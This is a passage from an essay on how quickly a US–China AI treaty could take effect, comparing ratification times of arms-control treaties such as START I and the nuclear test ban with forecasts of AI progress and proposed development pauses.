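The treaties between two governments mostly took effect faster than those among many. START I took longer because the Soviet Union collapsed five months after signing it, and the new states that inherited its weapons had to join. An agreement that needed only American and Chinese ratification might therefore take effect within a year of signing. But the table leaves out negotiation, and the talks that led to START I began in 1982.

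Whether this is fast enough depends on which forecast is right. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a scenario in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. A treaty signed at the start of that period and ratified as slowly as START I would take effect almost two years after the period ended. The group's plan allows more time. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The average multilateral treaty that Kelley and Pevehouse studied took almost four years to get from signature through the Senate. At that pace, a treaty signed in 2029 would be through the Senate by 2033, before the planned pause. If AI develops over several decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, even a treaty as slow as Kyoto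 would be in time.

Drafters can shorten the wait in some ways. Governments built most of the test ban's monitoring network even though the treaty never took effect, and they could likewise register chips and train inspectors before an AI treaty takes effect. A treaty can also let its own organisation make technical changes. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors could adopt new technology by a majority vote of member governments, while changes that needed approval by national legislatures took years longer and still apply in fewer countries. But senators may not want to give a body that includes China the power to change what they approved.

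Two governments can also pause an activity while they negotiate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union halted nuclear tests in November 1958 without a treaty. The pause had no agreed inspections or notice period, and it ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing a day or two after announcing that it would.
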